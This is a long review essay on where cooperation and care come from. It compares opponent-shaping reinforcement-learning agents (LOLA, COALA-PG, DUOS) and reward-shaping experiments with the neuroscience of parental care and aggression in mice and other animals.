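Reciprocity requires no concern for the other player, so it is a better test of what self-interested learners can do. Ordinary learners usually fail it because each treats its partner as a fixed part of the environment and learns to defect. In opponent shaping, an agent instead accounts for how its own behaviour affects what its partner learns.

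Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the best-known method, LOLA. Write V₁ and V₂ for the two agents' expected rewards, and suppose for simplicity that each agent's policy depends on a single adjustable number, θ₁ or θ₂. A naive learner changes θ₁ in whichever direction raises V₁. A LOLA agent predicts its partner's next learning step and adds a term for its own influence on that step:

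change in θ₁ = δ · ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + δη · (∂V₁/∂θ₂) · (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)

Here δ and η are step sizes. In the added term, ∂V₁/∂θ₂ measures how much the agent would gain from a change in its partner, and the last factor measures how the agent's policy changes the direction in which its partner learns. An agent that copies its partner's last move makes cooperation rewarding for the partner. The partner then learns to cooperate, which benefits the agent, so the added term favours copying.

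"Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness" tested LOLA agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a discount factor of 0.96, because cooperation needs agents that look far ahead. Mutual cooperation earned each agent −1 per round and mutual defection −2. Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98, so they defected almost constantly. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06, and their play matched tit-for-tat 81 per cent of the time, compared with 20.8 per cent for naive pairs. When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, the LOLA agent earned −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54. Both did better than agents in naive pairs, but the LOLA agent gained more.

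In the Coin Game, two agents collect coins, each of which matches one agent's colour. An agent gains 1 point for any coin it takes, but if it defects by taking a coin of the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour. About 80 per cent of the coins that LOLA agents took were their own colour, so self-interest alone had made them less harmful than the naive learners. That figure fell to about 60 per cent when the agents had to infer their partner's policy from its behaviour instead of reading it directly.

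LOLA assumes that its partner is a naive learner, so its prediction is also wrong whenever the partner is another LOLA agent. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent acts as if it can shape the other without adapting in turn.

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) removed the need to read the partner's policy or know its learning rule. Its method, COALA-PG, trains an agent over a long series of games during which its partner keeps learning. The method credits each action with the reward that follows in the current game and with the average reward across all later games that the partner's learning might affect. The agent can then learn that a move that lowers its own reward now makes its partner more cooperative later.

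These learning-aware agents learned to extort naive learners. An extorting strategy makes cooperation the partner's best response but takes most of the benefit. When two extorters met, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and both ended up cooperating. This happened reliably only in groups that mixed naive and learning-aware agents. Extortion earned more than defection against naive partners, while cooperation earned more than extortion against other learning-aware agents. Groups without naive learners stayed in mutual defection.

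Another experiment used a two-player version of Cleanup in which agents can "zap" each other, freezing the target for a while. COALA-PG agents zapped each other less and divided the cleaning more fairly than agents trained by earlier methods. When paired with a naive partner, they got it to zap less and do more of the cleaning. Although exploited, the naive partner still earned more than it did with agents trained by the earlier methods.

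In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026), agents no longer had to watch their partners learn over many games. Each agent had a neural network with a memory of the current 100-round game. The agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against simple fixed strategies chosen at random, without being told which kind it faced. It therefore had to work out its partner's strategy during play and adjust, which the researchers call in-context inference.

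They used two learning methods. One was a standard method, advantage actor-critic, which makes actions more likely if they turn out better than expected. The other, predictive policy improvement, trains a network to predict the next actions, observations and rewards. Before each move, the agent simulates 15 rounds ahead with this network and estimates the value, Q, of each action. It then chooses action a with a probability proportional to

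p(a) · exp(βQ(a))

where p(a) is the network's prediction of its own action and β sets how strongly the estimated value counts.

Both methods led to cooperation, but the agents defected when Weis and colleagues removed the fixed strategies or told the agents whom they were facing. Further experiments suggested that the cooperation came from mutual extortion. An agent that adapts to its partner within a game can be extorted, and a new agent trained against it learned to do so. When two extorters were trained together, they moved towards cooperation, although some actor-critic pairs later returned to defection.

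The newest method shows even more clearly that agents can cooperate without concern for each other. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) used training to discover a learning rule, DUOS, that adjusts an agent's policy after each 20-round match using only the agent's own payoffs and what it saw in play. When a DUOS agent played a naive learner in the prisoner's dilemma, both began by cooperating in about half the rounds. By the end of 50 matches, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9 per cent of rounds and the DUOS agent in 16.4 per cent. Two DUOS agents playing each other reached 99.8 per cent mutual cooperation.

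Self-interest only partly explains that last figure. Games between copies initially made up 40 per cent of the training mixture, and in those games the researchers credited each copy with the average of both copies' returns. When a DUOS agent met its copy, it therefore applied a rule shaped partly by a reward for the other's success.

### Where the regard for others comes from

Relatedness leads agents to help in these models because it is a weight on another's welfare. Rosseau and colleagues wrote that weight directly into the reward. *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) proposes a similar approach for engineers, with productivity in place of offspring and a measure of relatedness based on the agents' tasks and goals. A designer who can set the relatedness can set how much each agent helps. For Taylor-Davies and colleagues' agents, selection over many generations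 had the same effect without anyone choosing the relatedness. Kinship explains how evolution can produce care without a designer, but it gives no reason to expect care from a self-interested learner that has no such history.

Reciprocity works for self-interested learners, but it gives them no reason to help a recipient who can never repay. If q is zero, qb cannot exceed c, however much the recipient needs help. The experiments support this. Weis and colleagues' agents mostly defected once they had identified a fixed partner that did not reciprocate, and the DUOS agent gave least to the partner it could most easily manipulate. These agents cooperate because doing so changes how their partner will act, so their behavior is cooperation as defined here, but not care.

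Defenders can reply that the care people admire in animals began in these ways. A marmoset that crosses water for an unrelated infant expects nothing in return, but it probably has the urge because its ancestors spread their genes by rescuing their own young. Helping may need no return today even if a return explains its origin. Kuroda and colleagues favour this history but admit that its steps are hard to prove.

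The reply is persuasive about animals, because a marmoset inherits its response to infant calls and cannot easily unlearn it when the infant is unrelated. But an artificial agent that keeps learning can be trained to help only the partners that help it in return. Care for partners that don't reciprocate would last longer in an agent that stops learning or never gets the information it needs to tell its partners apart.

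## Are aggression circuits older or simpler than care circuits in animals?

A marmoset inherits both its response to infant calls and the means to fight. If the circuits for fighting were older or simpler than those for care, that might help to explain why aggression seems to come so easily. But age and simplicity are separate claims. The vertebrate eye, for example, is very old but complex. Comparing species can show which behaviour came first, but testing simplicity requires experiments on living brains. Many of the most informative experiments concern how adult mice treat pups, because an adult may carry a pup to its nest or kill it.

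### How widespread are fighting and care?

In most animal species, parents do not look after their young. Care is more common among vertebrates, although the groups differ greatly, as these estimates from Kuroda and colleagues show:

| Group | Share with parental care | Which parent |
|---|---|---|
| Bony fish | About 30% of families | Fathers more often than mothers |
| Amphibians | About 25% | Fathers alone as often as mothers alone |
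| Reptiles | About 10% | Never fathers alone |
| Birds | About 97% | Fathers alone in only about 1% |
| Mammals | All | Mothers always, fathers in fewer than 10% |

The figure for fish counts every family in which some care occurs, so the share of species may well be lower.

Fighting is more widespread than care. Covington, Newman and colleagues (2019) report in *Translational models of adaptive and excessive fighting* that animals of most species, including insects, attack members of their own species. They give no percentages for each group, so we can't compare fighting and care group by group, but the overall difference is hardly in doubt.

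A behaviour can be widespread because it is old or because it has evolved many times. Covington and colleagues think that fighting circuits evolved separately in insects, fish, reptiles and mammals, and Kuroda and colleagues say that care has also evolved many times. If so, neither behaviour has a single age. Separate origins are easy to accept for insects and mammals, but harder for fish, reptiles and mammals, whose brains share the same basic regions.

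Care in mammals probably evolved only once, since every mammal depends on its mother's milk. It may be older than mammals. Kuroda and colleagues describe a 306- to 309-million-year-old fossil of an early relative of mammals with its tail curled around a much smaller animal of the same kind. The pair looks like a parent sharing a den with its young. The two could have merely sheltered in the same place, but the fossil is the oldest evidence of parental care in any four-limbed animal.

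### Eggs in a defended territory

Kuroda and colleagues propose that vertebrate care began when males that were already defending a territory kept defending it once it contained eggs. Their main evidence comes from living fish, in which care by the father alone occurs in nine times as many genera as care by the mother alone. This paternal care usually consists of guarding eggs and occurs only in species that fertilise eggs outside the body. In many of these species, the female lays her eggs in the male's territory, so he protects his offspring by driving away intruders as he did before. He can still mate with other females that visit, and in some species females prefer a male that already has eggs.

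The first step towards care may therefore have required almost no new behaviour beyond leaving the eggs unharmed. It may not count as care-like behaviour as defined here, because a male that would have defended the territory anyway gives up nothing for the eggs. Some fathers clearly went further, such as the male South American lungfish, which guards its eggs and larvae in a nest and grows feathery filaments full of blood vessels on its fins. These probably exchange gases with the water, either to supply the young with oxygen or to let the father leave the nest less often to breathe.

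Evidence from male fish may not apply to mammalian mothers, however. In ray-finned fish, which include most living fish, care by fathers, by mothers and by both parents each evolved independently from no care, so maternal care did not have to evolve from paternal care. Among salamanders that fertilise their eggs internally, females care for the young in 58 per cent of species and males in none. Kuroda and colleagues think that mammals' ancestors resembled these salamanders in some ways.

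The proposal is therefore more about neurons than about behaviour. Kuroda and colleagues suggest that the mammalian care circuit came from neurons in the medial preoptic area (MPOA) that already controlled reproduction. The MPOA is important for male sexual behaviour in every vertebrate group tested. In mice, the part of it that matters most for care is also active when males mate. This overlap would be surprising if care had begun as an extension of female reproduction.

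The MPOA is also linked to care in distantly related animals. Logeman, Horvath and colleagues note in *Cell Type-Specific Hormonal Signaling Configures Hypothalamic Circuits for Parenting* (2025) that damage to it impairs care in birds and mammals, and that its activity increases during care in fish, frogs and mammals. Kuroda and colleagues leave open whether these animals inherited the same care neurons from a common ancestor, or whether a region that already dealt with mating and hormones took on a role in care several times during evolution.

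*A holistic review of fatherhood in humans and non-human animals* (Bales, Finnerty-Haggerty and colleagues, 2026) reports that in sticklebacks, small fish whose males guard the nest, fatherhood and territorial aggression involve some of the same proteins that switch genes on and off. But proteins that become more abundant in one state become less abundant in the other. Fatherhood therefore involves a different brain state from territorial aggression, which complicates the idea that care is simply a form of territorial defence.

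If the egg-guarding account is right, the first vertebrates to care for their young already fought, so aggression is older than care in that lineage. The account also implies that care required a fairly small change to a brain that could already court, mate and defend a nest site.

### The "reptilian" brain

Following Paul MacLean, Panksepp placed RAGE in a reptilian layer of the brain and CARE in a later, mammalian one. MacLean compared the brain's layers to "three interconnected biological computers", each with its own intelligence and memory (quoted in Steffen, Hedges and Matheson, 2022, *The Brain Is Adaptive Not Triune*). On this view, the reptilian brain stayed largely intact as newer brains evolved around it.

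Steffen and colleagues object that all vertebrates have the same basic brain regions, which differ mainly in proportion. They compare this to an elephant's trunk, which is a greatly altered snout rather than a new organ added to an old one. The supposed layers also don't work separately, since an emotional response involves the brainstem and the cortex as well as the regions MacLean considered emotional.

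Lampreys, jawless fish whose lineage split from other vertebrates very early, already have the main divisions of the vertebrate brain. According to *Five Breakthroughs*, these include the pallium, the region from which the mammalian neocortex, hippocampus and amygdala later developed. Reptiles therefore have their own version of the tissue that supposedly distinguishes mammals. Chin, Chang and Holmes (2022) stress that evolution modified every neural system in humans and other primates, including the older ones, although the growth of the cortex is the most conspicuous change.

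The layers are a particularly poor guide to aggression and care. *Five Breakthroughs* describes the brain before vertebrates as consisting of counterparts of the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain. The MPOA is at the front of the hypothalamus, and regions that control attack are further back. The periaqueductal gray, which contributes to both behaviours, is in the midbrain. Judging by location, the main centres for care are about as old as those for aggression.

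The location of care circuits in the hypothalamus doesn't show that care is as old as that region, because old brain regions can acquire new functions. The evidence that fighting came first is that many animals fight but don't care for their young, and this evidence doesn't depend on MacLean's theory.

### A switch between care and attack

Jamieson and Kohl (2026) explain in *Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour* that two groups of neurons, which inhibit each other, affect how a mouse treats a pup. One group is in the MPOA and promotes care. The other is in the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis (BNST), which receives signals about smell, and promotes attacks on pups. The two regions are so close that standard atlases of the mouse brain draw the border between them in different places. Males and females have both groups of neurons.

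A small model shows why such a pair works as a switch. Let m be the activity of the care neurons and b that of the attack neurons. Each group receives its own input, M or B, and loses two units of activity for every unit of activity in the other group:

m = M − 2b

b = B − 2m

Neither m, the activity of the care neurons, nor b, the activity of the attack neurons, can fall below zero. Suppose the care neurons' input M is 10 and the attack neurons' input B is 8. If the care neurons become active first, m is 10, and the attack neurons stay silent because 8 − 20 is negative. If the attack neurons become active first, b is 8, and the care neurons stay silent because 10 − 16 is negative. The same animal with the same inputs can therefore settle into either state, and each state maintains itself.

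If the attack neurons' input, B, falls from 8 to 4, the care neurons' activity, m, is 10 − 8 = 2 even when the attack neurons start out ahead. That is enough to silence the attack neurons, and m then rises to 10. The animal switches from attack to care although nothing has directly strengthened its care neurons. If the care neurons are destroyed instead, m is always zero and any input to the attack neurons produces attack. These numbers are invented, and real neurons behave much less neatly, but experimenters have made both kinds of change.

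Kuroda's group destroyed the central part of the MPOA on both sides of the brain in mice. The mice stopped retrieving pups, and both males and females began to kill them. They still ate and moved normally, and females still mated, became pregnant and gave birth, so general ill health can't explain the change. Jamieson and Kohl describe older experiments in which MPOA damage stopped rats from retrieving pups, grooming them and building nests. Later work confirmed the area's importance for care in mice, marmosets and sheep. When Kuroda's group activated a small set of MPOA neurons in virgin male mice, most of the males stopped killing pups.

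Reducing the signals that promote attack also has the effect the model predicts. The vomeronasal organ, a sense organ in the nose, detects chemicals that a mouse picks up by touching another animal. When surgery or a genetic change disables this organ in sexually inexperienced male mice, they look after pups instead of attacking them. Losing a sense organ can't give a brain a new ability, so these males must already have had a working care circuit.

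Neither care nor attack is simply what remains when the other is removed. TheLESION evidence makes the view that attack is the natural state, and care an interference with it, as well supported as the reverse. Destroying tissue in the MPOA can't create a new ability to kill, so females must already have had a circuit for attacking pups, which their care neurons normally suppress.

Jamieson and Kohl describe other ways to tip the balance:

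| Change | Animals | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Weak stimulation of certain neurons in the medial amygdala | Male mice | More grooming of pups |
| Strong stimulation of the same neurons | Male mice | Can trigger killing |
| Food deprivation | Virgin female mice | Neglect of pups or attacks on them |
| Food deprivation after repeated contact with pups | Virgin female mice | No attacks |
| High doses of a stress hormone in the brain | Virgin female rats | Killing of pups |
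| The same hormone after experience with pups | Virgin female rats | No killing |

Stimulating one set of neurons in the amygdala can produce either aggression or care, depending on the strength of the stimulation. This is hard to explain if the two behaviours have separate circuits.

### Is attack simpler?

The number of brain regions involved doesn't clearly show whether aggression circuits are simpler than care circuits. Covington and colleagues list nine connected regions behind fights between adult mammals, including the medial amygdala, the preoptic area and the BNST, all of which also take part in care. They also report that the fighting circuits overlap with those for sex, bonding and play. Similarly, some MPOA neurons linked to parenting in mice are also linked to helping other adults, which fits Stephanie Preston's theory that human altruism grew out of care for offspring.

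Attacks on pups and attacks on rivals are different kinds of aggression. In male mice, the medial amygdala contains one population of neurons associated with pup care and another associated with fights between males. Jamieson and Kohl also point out that nobody has directly shown that the hypothalamic centres for adult fighting drive attacks on pups. The switch between the MPOA and the BNST is therefore good evidence only about attacks on pups, which may not be the oldest or most common kind of aggression.

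A simple trigger can start either behaviour. Electrically stimulating the MPOA can make virgin females and even males behave maternally, and stimulating other parts of the hypothalamus can make an animal attack. But care may depend less on any one sense. Rats that lose one sense still respond to pups much as before and show clear deficits only when they lose two or more, whereas male mice stop attacking pups after losing one sense organ. The comparison is imperfect because mice rely more on smell than rats do, and damage to a mouse's main sense of smell also impairs its care.

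The best case for calling attack simpler than care is that the animal has less to do. A bite takes a moment, while a mother rat has to carry her pups to the nest, clean them, crouch over them, nurse them and keep the nest in order, day after day. Rats can raise litters without a cortex, but damage to part of the frontal cortex in otherwise intact rats disrupts the order in which they perform these tasks. Kuroda and colleagues warn experimenters that almost any stress or illness disturbs care. They suggest this may be because the carer's own survival depends on feeding and on freezing when a predator is near, but not on caring for young.

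Care is harder to perform and easier to disrupt in animals without young of their own, but it becomes much more robust in mothers. Jamieson and Kohl report that mother mice's care is remarkably resistant to stress around the time of birth. When something threatens an exposed pup, mothers tend to run to the pup and carry it to safety instead of fleeing.

### Care before attack in young males

In mice, care for pups develops before aggression toward them, even if aggression evolved first. Juveniles of both sexes start caring for pups quite suddenly between their fourteenth and fifteenth days, and they need no earlier social experience. The sexes diverge only in adulthood, when virgin females often care for pups without any training and virgin males often attack them.

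How often males attack pups varies between studies. In *Paternal behavior is controlled by preoptic Trpc5 neurons*, about 39 per cent of virgin males attacked pups and 56 per cent ignored them. All the males that had lived with a female until after she gave birth retrieved pups, even though the pups were unfamiliar and not their own. A male can therefore stop killing pups without recognising his own offspring, as long as his brain changes at about the time when any pups nearby are likely to be his.

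Male sex hormones account for part of the earlier change towards aggression. Castration makes male mice less aggressive towards pups. Logeman and colleagues found that the hormones act on the same MPOA neurons that drive care and change them in a way that promotes attack. So in a male mouse, adult hormones produce aggression towards pups by altering a brain that could already care for them. This is the reverse of Panksepp's order, but only for one kind of aggression and within one animal's lifetime.

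The Scientist's *When Males Kill Young* explains that many female mammals can't conceive while nursing. In several species, a male new to a group kills infants fathered by other males, which makes their mothers fertile again sooner. This infanticide fits Hamilton's category of selfishness because the killer gains offspring from it.

Adults can also learn to care. Jamieson and Kohl describe "sensitisation", in which repeated contact with pups turns an indifferent or even aggressive adult into a reliable carer. The evidence is clearest in virgin female rodents, but it happens in males too. It works in females without ovaries or a pituitary gland, so it doesn't depend on the hormones of pregnancy. The effect can last for weeks or months. Virgin female mice also start retrieving pups sooner if they live with a mother, partly because they watch her and partly because she herds them towards the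 nest.

### Crowding and the Agouti gene

Males of some species give care without going through these steps. Many male African striped mice look after pups, including pups that are not their own, which is unusual among mammals. Other males ignore or kill pups. In *Agouti integrates environmental cues to regulate paternal behaviour*, Rogers, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that living conditions explain much of the difference. Males that had lived alone after weaning were more caring, and males from more crowded groups were more likely to kill pups.

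The Transmitter's *Single gene sways caregiving circuits, behavior in male mice* reports that the isolated males had spent about two months alone. The researchers had expected isolation to make them less caring, not more, because it is stressful for most mice. Caring and aggressive males had the same types of neurons in the medial preoptic area (MPOA), with no extra circuit in the caring males, but the area was more active in the caring males.

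The activity of Agouti, a gene best known for its effect on fur colour, did differ. Living in a group raised its activity in the MPOA, and males with higher activity cared less for pups. To test whether the gene was a cause, Rogers and colleagues used a virus to increase its activity in the MPOA of males that had tolerated pups. These males then cared less for pups and became more likely to kill them. Changing the animals' hunger or food supply did not have the same effect on the gene as group living, so it seems to respond to long-term social conditions.

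The change is reversible. When the researchers moved aggressive males from groups to solitary housing for 16 days, Agouti activity fell and the males became more tolerant of pups. The neurobiologist Catherine Dulac, who was not involved, told The Transmitter that male parenting looks like "the default pathway that is repressed in some circumstances". That describes the striped mouse well but is less convincing as a general rule, because in laboratory mice the MPOA also has to suppress attack.

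Agouti is also only a partial explanation. In an interview for Live Science's *Scientists find genetic 'switch' in mice*, Forrest Rogers said that extra Agouti seemed to be enough to cause infanticide in some males, but that their current housing also affected the result. Nobody has yet identified which features of group life raise the gene's activity. Mice may also behave differently in cages than in the wild, where striped mice of both sexes help to raise young in large groups. Crowding alone can't turn males against pups, or those groups would fail.

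### Aggression in the service of care

Female laboratory mice are rarely aggressive until they have young to protect. In *Maternal aggression driven by the transient mobilisation of a dormant hormone-sensitive circuit*, Stagkourakis, Williams and colleagues (2025) placed an unfamiliar young female in the cages of 126 nursing mothers on three consecutive days. Forty-two per cent of the mothers attacked, and their attacks started sooner and lasted longer over repeated tests. Virgin females did not attack in the same test.

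The neurons responsible for maternal aggression are in the ventral premammillary nucleus, towards the back of the hypothalamus, and are also involved in fights between males. They are mostly silent in virgin females but fire readily in aggressive mothers, where the nursing hormones prolactin and oxytocin make them more excitable. When Stagkourakis and colleagues activated these neurons with light, mothers attacked within seconds. Destroying the neurons greatly reduced the attacks.

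The same stimulation in virgins, or in mothers that were not aggressive, only made the mice investigate the intruder more closely. Virgins also did not attack when the researchers delivered prolactin and oxytocin directly to the area and tested them two weeks after the treatment began. Pregnancy or nursing must first change something else in the brain. These females therefore need special preparation for aggression, although virgins often care for pups without any.

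Maternal defence resembles both aggression and care, since the mother harms one animal and protects others at some risk to herself. Aggression and care still compete from moment to moment. In a test with no intruder present, untreated mothers brought all their scattered pups back to the nest within a minute. Mothers whose attack neurons were being stimulated often failed to retrieve any in three minutes, although they never attacked the pups. Each group had only five mice, but the difference was large. Stagkourakis and colleagues suggest that the circuit makes a mother deal with the intruder before she returns to nursing.

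Fathers change in a similar way. *Brain aromatase and its relationship with parental experience and behavior* cites studies of house mice, California mice and prairie voles in which males became more aggressive towards male intruders after their pups were born, even as house mice stopped attacking pups. Becoming a parent therefore redirects aggression rather than reducing it overall, which would be hard to explain if care and aggression were two ends of a single scale.

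### Pups and fights as rewards

Female rats will press a lever to reach pups. Jamieson and Kohl note that they can press more often for pups than other rats do for cocaine in the same kind of test. But virgin female mice find pups' distress calls unpleasant. Virgin females learn to retrieve pups partly through dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in learning from reward. When researchers suppressed dopamine neurons whenever a mouse touched a pup, the mouse later became worse at retrieving.

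Fighting can be a reward too. Covington and colleagues describe insects, fish, reptiles and mammals that work for the chance to attack an opponent. *Attack Repertoires in Outbred Male CD1-Mice Are Associated with Nucleus Accumbens Neuroligin-2* describes a test in which a male mouse has 12 two-minute trials a day. If he presses a lever, a tone sounds, and a few seconds later a door opens and the experimenter lets in another male for him to fight.

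In a harder version of the task, only the first press after a set interval brings an opponent, and the experimenters lengthen the interval from one second to ten minutes over about a month. Mice press faster and faster as the end of the interval approaches, then fight far more viciously than they would to defend a territory. Yet the same mice fight normally when an intruder suddenly appears in their home cage. Blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, makes mice press less for a fight. The same region matters for care, since damaging it or blocking its dopamine receptors makes mother rats worse at retrieving their pups.

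*Operant social self-administration in male CD1 mice* cites research in which about 19 per cent of male mice of one strain chose fighting over food and kept seeking fights even when experimenters punished them. But researchers in such studies usually screen the males first and often drop the 20 to 30 per cent that don't fight. They also tend to pit an older male against a smaller, younger one that he is likely to beat. Males of the same strain will press a lever just to spend time with an equal on the other side of a mesh screen, so some of the lever-pressing for fights may be for company.

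Both behaviours can therefore reinforce themselves through the same reward system. The experiments don't show which reward is stronger, because they tested access to pups mainly in females and fighting in males chosen for aggression. They also compared pups with cocaine, but fighting with food. A fairer test would let each animal choose between a lever for a pup and a lever for an opponent, and would include virgins and parents of both sexes.

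### What survives of the two claims

Fighting is probably older than parental care in vertebrates. It is more widespread, it is useful even to species that abandon their eggs, and egg guarding may have evolved from it. But this difference in age matters little for living mammals, whose ancestors may have been caring for their young for 300 million years. In mice, the circuits for care and aggression are close together and inhibit each other. Nothing suggests that care still depends on a newer, weaker layer of the brain built on top of an aggressive one.

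Attack is simpler than care as a behaviour, but its circuits are not clearly simpler. Looking after a litter takes more skills, over a longer time, than biting an intruder, and it breaks down more easily in animals that are not parents. Which behaviour needs more preparation depends on the animal. A virgin male mouse usually has to mate or get used to pups before he will care for them, and a female usually has to become a mother before she will attack an intruder.

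## Do trained agents help others without a reward for doing so?

A male mouse that learns to look after pups already has neurons for doing so. An artificial agent starts with no such circuit, so experimenters can leave out all regard for others, add it in different forms, and observe when helping appears. Yoshida and Man did this most directly, with agents that had to keep their own energy in balance. Other researchers have added a dislike of inequality, an inner reward that evolves, or a penalty modelled on guilt. Two other experiments seem to have produced helping without any such addition, which would mean that care does not need a separate source.

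### One agent with food and one without

Frans de Waal found that capuchin monkeys separated by a mesh would share food when only one of them had any. Yoshida and Man reduced this situation to a few rules. At each step, a "possessor" with food either eats or passes food to a "partner", which can do nothing for itself. Each agent's energy is high or low. High energy drops to low with a probability of 0.1 per step, and low energy stays low until the agent eats. The episode ends if either agent has low energy for ten steps in a row.

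The possessor's reward depends on its drive, D, a measure of how far its internal state is from the ideal. At each step it earns

k(Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁)

where k is a constant, so whatever reduces the drive is rewarding. A possessor with high energy has a drive of about 0.05, and one with low energy has a drive of about 3. Yoshida and Man compared four kinds of possessor. The first responded only to its own energy. The second could also see its partner's energy. The third could not see it, but had a drive coupled to its partner's:

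D = D(possessor) + 0.5 × D(partner)

The fourth had both the sight and the coupling. A coupled possessor reduces its drive by about 1.5 when it feeds a hungry partner, half as much as when it is hungry and feeds itself.

Possessors without the coupling rarely passed any food, whether or not they could see that the partner needed it. Coupled possessors kept both agents fed. Those that couldn't see the partner's energy passed food very often, apparently as a precaution, while those that could see it passed food more selectively, when the partner's energy was low.

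The reward is for changes in drive, not for time alive. If we ignore discounting, the rewards of a whole episode add up to k times the difference between the first drive and the last, however long the episode was. A well-fed possessor therefore loses nothing when its partner starves, even though this ends the episode. If it had earned a point for every step survived, it would have had a selfish reason to share, and the experiment could not have separated care from self-interest.

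### Reading a partner's need

The second world was a row of five squares, with the partner trapped at one end and the food at the other. The possessor had to fetch food before eating or delivering it. Energy now varied continuously, falling by 0.003 at each step and rising by 0.1 with each meal, and the episode ended if either agent's energy differed from the ideal by more than 1.

In one set of tests, the possessor also had to work out how its partner was doing. Each agent displayed an "expression", a set of five numbers that a fixed neural network computed from its energy. Both agents had the same network, much as animals of one species share facial expressions. The possessor trained a second network, the decoder, to recover its own energy from its own expression, and then applied the decoder to its partner's. For comparison, some possessors had a decoder with random, untrained settings.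 The table gives the average length of the test episodes in steps, with 95 per cent confidence intervals from 20 runs:

| | Sees partner's expression | Coupled drive | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained decoder** | 356 ± 29 | 2,147 ± 558 | 2,625 ± 499 |
| **Untrained decoder** | 368 ± 31 | 1,628 ± 795 | 1,125 ± 802 |

A partner that starts at the ideal level and never eats lasts about 333 steps. The possessors that only saw the expression therefore did little or nothing to keep their partners alive. Coupling made episodes about six times as long. Adding sight to coupling may have lengthened them further, but the intervals for the two conditions overlap.

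The second row is harder to explain. An untrained decoder gives the possessor no reliable information about its partner, yet many partners survived much longer than they could have without food. Yoshida and Man did not expect this and suggest only that it may have to do with energy being continuous, because it did not happen in the simpler world. It is also possible that, because a random network still gives different outputs for different expressions, feeding the partner happened to reduce the coupled drive in some runs. That would also explain the wide variation between runs. Either way, this help involved some regard for the partner, since it appeared only in coupled possessors, whose reward included a badly measured term for the partner.

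In the third world, both agents moved freely, but either could have an accident that left it unable to move. Accidents happened on average once in 2,000 steps. An injured agent died after about 300 steps unless the other brought it food. Again, only coupled agents learned to help. Selfish agents might have gained from rescuing each other, but with a discount factor of 0.99, a benefit 2,000 steps away is worth almost nothing.

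Agents can't attack each other in any of these worlds. A possessor can neglect its partner but can't rob or injure it, so the experiments show what helping required but not whether harm would have required less. The worlds are also tiny, and Yoshida and Man report only one strength of coupling. A coupled agent also couldn't escape its partner's distress by moving away, because the distress counted equally at any distance, so it never had to choose between leaving and helping.

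### Envy, guilt and three buttons

An agent can also care about how its rewards compare with everyone else's. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, took a model of this from behavioural economics. With N agents, agent i's reward becomes

rᵢ − α/(N − 1) · Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

where the sums cover all the other agents j. The weight α penalises an agent for being behind the others, which resembles envy, and β penalises it for being ahead, which resembles guilt. Agents seldom pick apples at the same moment, so the comparison uses running totals in which older rewards gradually fade.

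Three small games in the paper's appendix offer something that Gathering lacked, a harmful act and a helpful act that are equally easy to perform. Two agents occupy separate rooms, one with more apples than the other, and affect each other only through a button:

| Game | Who has the button | What the button does | Which learners used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictate | The richer agent | Sends its uneaten apples to the other room | Guilt-prone |
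| Give | The richer agent | Adds apples to the other room, at no cost to itself | Guilt-prone |
| Take | The poorer agent | Removes the other agent's uneaten apples without gaining them | Envious |

As theory predicts, ordinary self-interested learners did not learn to press any of the buttons when neither harming nor helping brought them a reward. This directly supports the symmetry between pointless cruelty and unreturned kindness in the forager example. Only Dictate tests care in the full sense, because agents in Give lose nothing by giving.

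The bigger games were Cleanup and Harvest, in which every agent also had a beam for fining others. Self-interested learners did badly in both. In Cleanup, when all five agents were guilt-prone, two of them came to clean the river regularly, and the group earned far more. Cleaning is the quickest way for an agent to stop being ahead, because it makes apples grow for the others. Envy did not help in Cleanup. In Harvest, a single envious agent among five stopped the others from stripping the orchard by fining those that took too much, but the group lost much of its reward to the fines.

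The design of the beam partly explains why envy had its effect through harm. Firing takes 1 from the agent that fires and 50 from its target, so with two agents it narrows a large gap by 49. An envious agent gains by firing if α is above about 0.02. Handing over one apple narrows the gap by only 2, so in a single round a guilt-prone agent gains by giving only if β is above 0.5. A smaller β can be enough in a longer game, where the penalty recurs at every step until the gap closes. If firing had given the target 50 instead, helping would have required no more sacrifice than harming.

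Hughes and colleagues also found that most of the group had to be prone to guilt, because others could easily exploit agents that were. Delaying the added reward removed its benefit. An agent that receives the penalty long after it took too many apples has little chance of connecting it to what it did.

### Letting evolution choose the reward

*Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) used simulated evolution to shape how agents respond to others' success, which Hughes and colleagues had specified by hand. Its 50 agents played Cleanup and Harvest in groups of five. Besides the reward for apples, an agent could earn an inner reward, which a very small neural network computed from every player's recent rewards. Learning changed the agent's policy, while evolution slowly changed the inner network. Evolution could have produced a network that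 gave no weight to other players' rewards, or even one that rewarded an agent for others' losses.

What happened in Cleanup depended on how the agents met and on what evolution selected for:

| Grouping of agents | Inner reward | Result in Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| Random | None | No reward for anyone |
| Random | A separate one for each agent | No better |
| Cooperators with cooperators | None | No better |
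| Cooperators with cooperators | A separate one for each agent | High reward |
| Random | One for the whole group, selected for the group's total reward | High reward |

When agents are grouped at random, an inner reward that makes an agent clean mostly provides apples for its competitors, so selection works against it. Grouping cooperators together solves this problem, much as relatedness does in Hamilton's rule, because the apples then go to others with the same tendency. But even with the most cooperative companions available, agents did not learn to clean unless an inner reward made cleaning rewarding at the time.

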